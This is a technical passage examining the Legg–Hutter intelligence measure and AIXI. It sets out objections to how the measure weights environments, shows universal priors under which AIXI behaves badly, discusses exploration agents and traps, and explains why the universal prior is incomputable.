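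The order relation does not even place the table learner above the random agent. Suppose the history contains 1,000 tries of each of two actions, in which "up" always paid 1 and "down" always paid 0. Then the payments swapped, and stayed that way for another 100 tries of each. Under the mixture, "down" is now very likely to keep paying. The learner's averages still favour "up" by 0.91 to 0.09. If 100 cycles remain, the learner will earn about 5 and the random agent about 50. After most other histories the learner does better, so the relation leaves the two unranked. Hutter himself asked how useful ⪰ would be for policies of intermediate intelligence, and on this evidence it is not much use. (He also defined a time-bounded version, which he considered more practical.)

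The score depends only on behaviour, so Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as high as a clever algorithm that behaved identically. They deliberately leave out efficiency, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

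No policy is at least as good as π in every environment and better in some. If a policy π′ does better than π in one environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can then build an environment that produces that history and gives the maximum reward forever if the next action is the one π takes, and no reward otherwise. In this environment, π does better than π′.

Balanced Pareto optimality is a stricter condition that lets gains in some environments make up for losses in others. A policy π has this property if, for every policy π′,

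Σ_ν w_ν × (V_ν^π − V_ν^π′) ≥ 0,

where w_ν is the prior weight of environment ν. In the earlier example of two environments with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, where the first action settles everything, policy A gains 0.7 over policy B in one and loses 0.3 in the other. The balance of 0.4 favours A. Both policies are Pareto optimal, but only A is balanced Pareto optimal.

Splitting the sum in two turns the condition into Υ(π) ≥ Υ(π′), where Υ uses the same weights. Balanced Pareto optimality is therefore equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. The theorem that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal thus adds no independent support to the claim that AIXI has maximal intelligence. The same thesis identifies the policy with the lowest score, a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimises expected reward under the mixture.

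### The weight of simple environments

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less. Legg and Hutter also note, when discussing how to approximate the score, that short programs contribute by far the most.

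An environment of complexity 101 has a weight of only 2^−101, but there are very many such environments, so the combined weight of complex environments can be much larger. As an illustration, if all strings of n bits equally share a total weight of 1/(n(n+1)), the weights across all lengths add up to 1. The strings with individual weights below 2^−100 are then those of 88 bits or more, and their combined weight is 1/88, or just over 1%. Under weights like these Alexander's description is fair, though the share left for complex environments is far larger than 2^−100. For the actual prior, that share depends on the reference machine.

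A low-complexity environment also need not be easy or narrow. Leike and Hutter note that the universal mixture belongs to AIXI's class if its weights are lower semicomputable. A program that approximates the mixture need not be long, and facing it amounts to facing a random draw from all the other environments. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by description length, not difficulty, so the score does not simply reflect success at easy tasks. Alexander's objection still applies for anyone who wants success in a particular complex setting to count, since an agent could be superb at running a hospital and get almost no credit for it.

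### Letting environments vote

Alexander's alternative, which covers only deterministic agents and environments, treats the environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. Because there are infinitely many voters, Alexander can't decide the election by counting votes, so he uses an ultrafilter, which is a collection of sets of voters that count as winning. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement is winning, but never both. Any set that contains a winning set is also winning, and so is the overlap of two winning sets. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning set.

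Every two agents are then either ranked or tied, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The approach comes from the theory of elections. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, under some reasonable conditions, an election with finitely many voters and at least three options must have a dictator, a single voter who always gets their way. An election with infinitely many voters can avoid this by using a free ultrafilter. Here the voters are environments, so a dictator would mean judging intelligence by one environment. That would not work, because Alexander proves that for any agent and any one deterministic environment, a recording of the agent's actions would do just as well.

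A free ultrafilter removes the bias towards simple environments, but it overcorrects. Results in finitely many environments can never determine which of two agents ranks higher, and only finitely many environments have a complexity below a million. An agent could fail in all of those environments without any effect on its rank.

Another difficulty is that a policy can tie with one that it sometimes beats and never does worse than. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that p beats q in every environment that opens with a 0, and q beats p in every environment that opens with a 1. The choice of ultrafilter determines which of these two sets is on the list of winners. If it is the first, p ranks above q. Policy r copies p after a 0 and q after a 1, so it never does worse than either. It still ties with p, because it beats p only in environments that open with a 1, and that set is not on the list.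 Alexander proves that this kind of combination of two agents always ties with one of them.

The votes also ignore the size of a win, so earning 10,000 more than a rival counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a copy with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000 and another with them multiplied by 0.00001. Ignoring margins lets him prove that if A beats A′ and B beats B′, then an agent that acts as A after an even first observation and as B after an odd one beats the corresponding combination of A′ and B′. He leaves open whether the Legg–Hutter measure has this property, but simple arithmetic suggests that it doesn't. Suppose even and odd first observations are equally likely, A earns 0.4 after an even one and 0.9 after an odd one, B does the reverse, and A′ and B′ always earn 0.5. A and B each score 0.65 and beat their rivals,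 but their combination earns 0.4 in both cases and loses to the rivals' combination, which earns 0.5.

Alexander does not claim that his comparisons are practical. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one, so there is no way to work out which agent his comparison ranks higher. He thinks of the ultrafilter as a parameter that combines many arbitrary choices, including how to discount the future and how much risk to accept. The Legg–Hutter measure also contains an arbitrary choice, the reference machine, although a reference machine can be written down and a free ultrafilter cannot. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

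### The appeal to Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski (2025) approach the measure from economics in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome the idea of tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across a wide range of environments, but object to how the measure weights those environments. They argue that people differ enormously in what they mean by "simplicity", and say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, coexist throughout nature.

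Legg and Hutter define simplicity exactly, as program length on a reference machine, so the complaint about vagueness doesn't quite apply to them, although the same problem then arises in choosing the machine. The point about galaxies is also weak, since a short program can generate an elaborate world. But the request for a foundation is reasonable, and the proofs about the universal prior don't provide one.

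Legg and Hutter base their own defence on what people count as intelligent. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots them, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player might have missed the pattern, said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, and conclude that a measure should reward the correct use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. That is a fair account of how people use the word "intelligent", but it builds the razor into the definition, so a high score can't be a reason to trust the razor.

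Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, with a set of actions, a set of states of the world and a value for each combination. They first discard any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They say there is no single best way to choose among the rest. This procedure is sound for a small, well-specified problem, but if the actions are policies and the states are all computable environments, the first step discards nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal. The procedure could compare agents only over a much narrower set of environments, which somebody would have to choose.

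Dominitz and Manski are mainly interested in problems that more data of the same kind can't solve, such as how a patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't receive. AIXI's problem with the two levers is of this kind, and only the prior can settle it. Dominitz and Manski would call a confident choice of prior here "incredible certitude", Manski's term for conclusions that rest on strong assumptions with little credibility.

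### Use of the measure in 2026

Despite these objections, the measure is still used as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 with both Legg and Hutter among its authors, uses it to describe a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in AIXI. The continuum includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean roughly the level of a median human, and, well above that, artificial superintelligence (ASI). They say that their use of the score "is not literal". In practice they set the levels for AGI and ASI by comparison with people, which doesn't require calculating a Legg–Hutter score. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

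They also explain how to compare AIXI fairly with a language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so its counterpart is the language model's architecture together with its training method. A fair comparison with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's guarantee takes effect only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

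Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure systems meant to be useful in this one. One could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A less restrictive option is to keep every environment and choose a reference machine on which the relevant ones have short programs. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues warn that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance".

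## Universal priors under which AIXI fails

AIXI can be defined with any universal machine, and the definition provides no basis for preferring one. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave badly, to examine how much the choice can matter. These priors give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so the general theorems about AIXI still hold under them.

### Scrambling the actions

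The first construction is for an agent with a finite lifetime, whose discount factors are zero after cycle m. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary reference machine. A new machine U′ reads the first m bits of its program as a mask and runs the rest on U. In each cycle where the mask has a 1, U′ flips the agent's action before passing it on. After cycle m, it passes actions on unchanged. U′ is universal because a mask of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U.

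If coin tosses fill the program tape, all masks are equally likely, so the program behind the mask receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent's lifetime is one cycle and, under U's mixture, the expected reward is 0.9 for action 0 and 0.2 for action 1. On U′, each action has an even chance of being swapped for the other before it reaches the program, so both have an expected reward of 0.55. Over a longer lifetime, the agent may learn a lot about the program, but it never learns which action to prefer next because each cycle has its own mask bit.

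Every policy therefore maximises expected reward under this prior, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Hutter's order relation also becomes useless, since it ranks all policies as equal.

Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior and accept that its machine, U′, is unnatural. U′ has no programs of m bits or fewer. Its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance, and the result no longer holds for the same machine if the agent lives longer.

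### Punishing every deviation

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't need a finite lifetime. It uses an environment ν built from any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. As long as the agent's actions match π, ν copies ξ. From the first deviation on, ν always gives a reward of 0. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approximate ξ from below and compute π, so ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments.

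For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ξ gives positive weight to every environment, so ξ′ does too, and the weights of ξ′ still sum to at most one. Therefore, ξ′ is a universal mixture.

With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.05. Dividing each weight by their sum gives about 0.909 for ν and 0.091 for ξ. The normalized weights don't change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens on π's path.

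Now suppose the agent has followed π so far and is considering a different action. If it continues with π, its expected reward is the same under ν and ξ, and therefore also under ξ′. (Expected rewards here are weighted averages over the future, so they lie between 0 and 1.) If it deviates, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most

1/1.1 × 0 + 0.1/1.1 × 1 ≈ 0.091.

This is less than 0.1, so the agent keeps following π whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. For any other ε, the limit is ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI will abandon π only if it expects almost nothing from continuing to follow it.

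This is a more extreme form of the two-lever problem. The safe lever there gave a reward of 0.5, but here a reward barely above 0.1 is enough to keep the agent on a safe policy, and a smaller ε lowers that threshold further. Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Let π get every third bit right and the others wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI can also get stuck on any slot machine that pays something on average, even when other machines are available.

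They note one exception in the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward. Once the pattern is clear, such an agent can tell when π is about to mispredict a bit. It then expects almost no reward from following π, so it has no reason to continue.

A single accidental deviation could also end the agent's belief in the punishment, if a positive reward followed. Such a reward is impossible under ν, so it would reduce ν's weight to zero and leave the agent with ξ. But the agent will not deviate deliberately, because it is about 91% confident that the punishment is real.

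### Low-scoring AIXIs and rigged measures

Distant rewards are heavily discounted, so controlling AIXI's early actions is enough to control nearly all of its value. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, rewards after the first 90 cycles make up less than 1% of the total. There are only finitely many histories of up to 90 cycles, so one can choose ε small enough that π's expected value exceeds ε after each of them. AIXI then copies π for 90 cycles, and its value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment, computable or not.

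This means AIXI can score badly on the Legg–Hutter measure, which is a policy's expected reward under a universal mixture. Suppose the measure uses ξ. A table can store the first 90 actions of the policy with the lowest possible score, so some computable policy scores almost as low. An AIXI that is dogmatic about that policy will also score close to the minimum. AIXI is certain to have the highest score only if it and the measure use the same prior.

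Changing the intelligence measure while keeping AIXI the same can also make AIXI score badly. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

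Finally, any computable policy π can score close to the maximum. If the measure's prior is dogmatic about π, an AIXI that behaves almost exactly like π gets the top score, so π scores nearly as high. Leike and Hutter note that this includes even the policy "do nothing". If the agent's lifetime is finite, the result holds for every policy, because a finite table can list everything the agent will do.

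These results show that rankings of agents by intelligence depend on a machine that the theory leaves unspecified. They don't show that AIXI would perform badly on an ordinary machine, or that Legg and Hutter were wrong to expect a simple learner to outscore a random agent.

### Pareto optimality is no help

Pareto optimality is defined without a prior, but it can't single out AIXI because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy's choice at the point where the two first differ.

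That environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment needs only finite memory, so the same argument works for much smaller classes of environments.

Hutter also proved that if any policy learns to act optimally in every environment of a class, along a given course of events, then AIXI does too. Leike and Hutter reply that no policy does this for the class of all computable environments. They conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

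### Why prediction escapes

A pure predictor can't get trapped like this, because the next bit arrives whatever it predicted, and a false hypothesis that makes bad predictions loses its weight. If a predictor starts with a weight of 0.5 on a false hypothesis and 0.05 on ξ, its total extra logarithmic loss compared with ξ is at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however long the sequence. This follows from a bound that Sterkenburg states for any pool of predictors.

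The dogmatic AIXI has this guarantee too. On π's path, ξ′ gives each history exactly 0.55 times the probability that ξ gives it, so the extra loss is only about 0.86 bits in total. As in the lever example, the agent is wrong only about actions it never takes.

For prediction, then, it is reasonable to treat the choice of universal machine as a detail. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For AIXI, this practice would allow the result that its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, but exclude any claim that it acts well.

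Even in prediction, the constant from changing the machine can be large if the predictor only approximates the universal mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an average-case guarantee for learned predictors keeps its form when the machine changes, with constants that depend only on the two machines. But if complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, the bound multiplies the predictor's approximation error by a factor of order 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

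### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Making this a rule requires a test that such machines fail. Legg and Hutter answered that the translation constants between "reasonable" machines are small, so one could require short translations in both directions between a candidate and some trusted machine U.

This rules out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because that prior's machine needs m extra bits to run U's programs, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles. The dogmatic prior passes, since Leike and Hutter calculate that its machine needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up. That is 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 10 bits for ε = 0.001.

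A machine that reads the first four bits of its program shows how 4 bits can be enough. If they are 0000, it runs the rest on U normally. For the other fifteen combinations, it also runs the rest on U, but cuts off all reward once the agent departs from π. Every program for U still works with 0000 in front, but the programs that cut off reward hold 15/16 of the weight, so deviating from π is worth at most 1/16.

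In the other direction, U needs a program that describes π, ε and U itself, which is short if π is something like "always take action 0". A limit on translation length strict enough to exclude this machine would also exclude almost every other machine. The test also depends on U, which is itself an arbitrary choice.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid relying on a trusted machine. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. For example, the rigged machine described earlier prints an irregular string s from a one-bit program. If s records a million coin tosses, this machine prints s with a probability of at least 1/2 when fed random bits, compared with about 2^−1,000,000 for an ordinary machine. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the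 rigged one.

To measure how natural each universal machine is, Müller defined a random walk over all of them. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that the current one emulates from then on. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

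Müller proved that no such shares exist. In one sequence of universal machines, the walk passes from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. The walk therefore has a chance of ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29, of following the sequence forever and never returning. Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set. Relabelling the outputs of all its machines by any computable rule gives another set that works equally well.

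Müller concluded from the relabelling problem that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail. Strings describe things only by convention. One physicist might record the state of a gas with the positions first and another with the velocities first, and the same state can then have different complexities. This is a strong argument against any method that treats relabelled machines alike, though a method could avoid it by taking one encoding as given, such as the output format of a particular robot's sensors. Even a successful search for a natural machine might not have helped AIXI, because a machine that is dogmatic about a simple policy is easy to imitate and so would probably have counted as fairly natural.

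Two papers from 2026 return to the question. One of them, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers averaging over universal machines instead of choosing one. If the weights on the machines are arbitrary, averaging produces the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. Singling out a family of machines that is especially good for induction therefore requires restricting the weights, and the restriction must again be chosen.

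*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests choosing the machine by convention. Everyone would agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages by counting the interpreters as part of their background information. This would make complexities comparable between people, which is useful in a theory of prediction, but an agreement cannot ensure that the chosen machine gives AIXI enough reason to explore.

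### Exploration and its dangers

If no choice of machine is safe, one can change the agent instead. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and it never learns about what it doesn't explore. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still cited the dogmatic prior as a notable example of this problem.

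Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments whatever universal prior it uses, so the difficulty isn't limited to badly chosen machines. But a Bayesian agent will eventually act optimally if it considers only environments where it can see the full state and return from any state to any other, and if it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

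For the full class, Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp in 2013. It explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and otherwise acts like AIXI. Under some conditions on discounting, the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, whichever reference machine it uses.

Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also doesn't account for traps, which are situations with low rewards and no way out. Once an agent is in a trap, no action is better than any other, so the agent counts as acting optimally. In the lever example, exploring raises the reward to 1 forever in environment A and reduces it to 0 forever in environment B, and the agent meets the standard in both.

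A more recent proposal has the same weakness. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but at every step it has a small fixed probability τ of choosing at random instead.

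They prove that for any ε above zero, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value in every environment of the class. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this for ε below 1/4. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the prior weights are distributed, so a dogmatic choice of weights can delay AIQI from reaching near-optimal value but can't prevent it.

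The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's future behavior, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee handle this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Their theorem sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the performance it guarantees.

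It offers no protection against traps either. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem allows τ to be at most 0.0005, or an average of one random choice per 2,000 cycles. With two levers, half of those choices fall on the right lever. In environment B, an AIQI agent that had correctly settled on the left lever would still eventually pull the right lever, typically within several thousand cycles, and earn nothing from then on. Its value and the best achievable value would then both be 0, so the theorem would still hold.

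## Why the universal prior cannot be computed

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure both rely on a universal prior, which no program can compute, however much time or memory it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the core of the argument for this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper on universal prediction. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

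### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam argued that if there were a correct degree of confirmation, a machine that predicted using it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg states two requirements for such a machine. It must be computable, and on every computable sequence of bits it must reach a point after which it always gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

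No predictor meets both requirements. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns a probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1, we make that bit 0. Otherwise we make it 1. A short program that includes the predictor can generate this sequence, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

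Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n ones in t bits, it gives another 1 a probability of (n+1)/(t+2), which is the prediction of a Bayesian who initially treats every bias of a coin as equally likely. Before any data, this probability is 1/2, so we write 1. It then rises to 2/3, so we write 0, which brings it back to 1/2, and we write 1 again. Continuing this way produces 101010…, which defeats Laplace's rule even though its pattern is obvious. One can add a check for alternating bits, but the improved predictor is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats it.

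On the sequence constructed to defeat it, a predictor has a logarithmic loss of at least one bit per prediction, while a predictor with that sequence built in has zero loss. The argument therefore rules out even a computable predictor whose total loss stays within a constant of every other computable predictor's.

Carnap did not accept that a method should detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law under which the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. He wanted to admit only laws of "finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods should too. Laplace's rule fails even by Carnap's standard, because it misses the pattern in 101010…, where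 each bit depends only on the one before.

Putnam thought a different method could meet both requirements. It lists hypotheses in the order people propose them and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg argues that this method is in the same position as Bayesian prediction. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method is a computable predictor and the diagonal argument defeats it. If people invent them, the method is not a complete rule for prediction, and a Bayesian could ask for outside suggestions too.

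### A class that contains its own universal member

If a predictor need not be computable, an easy solution is to mix all computable probability measures. The mixture's predictions converge to the right ones whichever measure is true. Solomonoff described this mixture in 1964 and noted that it was not computable, so it lies outside the class of predictors it combines.

Levin's framework avoids this by a familiar method from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would be another such function, but it would differ from each f_n at n, so it would not be on the list. So no program can list them all. A program can list all computable functions if the list includes those whose programs sometimes run forever, because it then only has to list all programs.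 The function g defined from this new list is on the list, perhaps as f₁₇, and there is no contradiction because f₁₇(17) never returns an answer.

Lower semicomputable semimeasures do the same for probabilities. A machine may stop producing output, so the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Because the class allows this loss, a program can list all its members, and the universal mixture M is one of them. A program can approximate M from below by running the approximations of more and more members in parallel and adding up their weighted values.

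*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same kind of diagonal sequence to prove that M itself is not computable. Each bit of the sequence is chosen so that M gives it a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it. If M were computable, the sequence would be computable too, and would have some positive weight in the mixture, say 2^−100. By dominance, M would give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−100. But M gives the first 101 bits a probability of at most 2^−101, which is a contradiction.

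### What the missing probability might mean

The missing probability could be the chance that the interaction ends, or just a defect in the predictors. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as total ignorance. Suppose a semimeasure assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1 and 0.3 to it being 0. The missing 0.2 could belong to either, so the probability of a 1 is between 0.5 and 0.7. On this interpretation, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral to evaluate a policy under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

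If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst that can follow a gap is no reward, which is also what death would bring. Each policy then has the same value under both interpretations. The values can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In the earlier example, the agent receives 1 or 2 in each cycle, and each choice of 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2. If a gap means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, less than the 1 from always choosing 1. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst case after a gap is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, which raises the value of always choosing 2 to 4/3, more than the value of always choosing 1.

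The interpretations differ further when rewards are negative. An agent that expects only punishment will prefer death if death counts as zero reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such "suicidal" agents in 2016. An agent that is pessimistic about the missing probability would instead expect the worst possible punishment, though Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Sterkenburg doubts the death interpretation for a different reason. If we can encode any learning problem as a sequence of bits, we could encode the end of the world that way too, and the probabilities would not need a gap.

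Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one, which turns the 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. Rescaling can change what a predictor learns. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier result about an uncomputable sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it. M's predictions of the copied bits don't converge to certainty, but the rescaled predictions do. However, the rescaled prior is only limit computable, while M can be approximated from below.

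A more drastic remedy removes every program that eventually stops producing output. Checking whether a program keeps producing output forever is harder than checking whether it halts. Leike and Hutter prove that for some reference machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

### Why the difficulty returns

M belongs to its own class as a probability assignment, but prediction requires the ratio M(x1) / M(x), which is only limit computable. If the current estimates are 0.010 for M(x) and 0.009 for M(x1), the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.9. If the search then finds a program with weight 0.008 whose output begins with x0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 0.018 and the prediction drops to 0.5.

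Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no other method can approximate these predictions from below. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof:

1. Suppose that some program does approximate the predictions from below. Give it the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, and let it approximate, for each string, the probability that another 1 follows.
2. The sequence 111… is computable, so M comes to predict it with confidence, and at some point one of the estimates passes 1/2. The estimates can only rise, so the true probability is also above 1/2.
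3. Write a 0 after that run of ones. Then add more ones until an estimate passes 1/2 again, write another 0, and continue like this forever.
4. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But M gives infinitely many of its bits, the 0s, a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the theorem that M converges to the right predictions on every computable sequence.

The second step fails if the estimates can fall as well as rise, because an estimate above 1/2 may later drop back, so the program can't determine when to write the 0.

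Sterkenburg explains why widening the class again, to all limit computable predictors, doesn't work either. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A computer with access to one could calculate any limit computable predictor and therefore run Putnam's construction against it. The resulting sequence is limit computable, so the predictor fails on a sequence of the kind it was meant to handle. The same argument applies with stronger oracles, so no wider class of this kind helps.

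Anyone who predicts with M has to stop the approximation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. A computer can't use the method if no program could make that decision.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Logicians sort problems into levels by how powerful a computer is needed to solve them. Level 1 contains what an ordinary computer can calculate. Level 2 contains what a computer with a halting oracle could calculate, which is exactly what an ordinary computer can calculate in the limit. Level 3 contains what a computer could calculate with an oracle that also answers halting questions about level-2 machines, and so on.

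Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, collects the results for agents. The table lists the level that is enough to choose the best action after any history, and the level that is enough to choose one whose value is within some fixed ε of the best.

| Agent | Best action | Nearly best action |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | 2 | 1 |
| Knows its environment, which is lower semicomputable | 3 | 2 |
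| AIXI | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | 4 | 3 |

The extra level for the best action comes from ties. The value that AIXI gives to each action is limit computable, but if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates can overtake each other forever, and a program that always picks the higher estimate may never settle on an action. Deciding whether two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger one when they differ. An agent that accepts a small loss doesn't have to decide whether they are equal. For example, it can switch actions only when the other estimate is ahead by more than ε/2. Once the estimates have nearly stopped changing, it will not switch again.

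The last row of the table is for the definition in Hutter's 2005 book, which takes the limit differently. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and continues forever without further reward. An agent using this definition chooses the second action because it counts only futures that never end. The definition is therefore a poor way to maximise expected reward, and it also raises the problem's level of incomputability.

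The thesis also proves that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, one could program an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after any deviation. AIXI's predictions about its own policy become accurate, so its expected reward in this environment would fall towards 0. But the environment predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight, say one in a million. The expected reward from deviating would therefore always be at least a millionth. Eventually AIXI would expect more reward from deviating than from its own policy, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

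For some reference machines, even nearly optimal behaviour is uncomputable. Leike builds a prior that includes an environment in which a signal can refer to any program. After the signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, but if it doesn't, the environment later ends. The better action's value is higher by at least 1/8, so any agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly. Computing such an agent's choices would therefore solve the halting problem.

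In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter state more strongly that AIXI is not limit computable. The proofs in the thesis establish this for Hutter's 2005 definition, at least on some machines. For the definition used since then, they show that level 3 is enough, but not that it is necessary. The proof that level 2 is too low applies to an agent that knows a specially built environment, not to one that plans with a universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter therefore write only that AIXI "may be" as hard as level 3.

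They also point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world that contains another AIXI need not be among its hypotheses. A version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that Kim and Lee also use, removes this mismatch. One such oracle is limit computable, so this version has an anytime algorithm that uses random choices. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any result proved for the original AIXI.

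### Neth's dilemma

The two main objections to the universal prior are that nobody can compute it and that it depends on a reference machine. Its advocates respond to the first by recommending a computable approximation, and to the second by arguing that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. In any computable environment, the predictions of any two universal priors converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other, with probability one.

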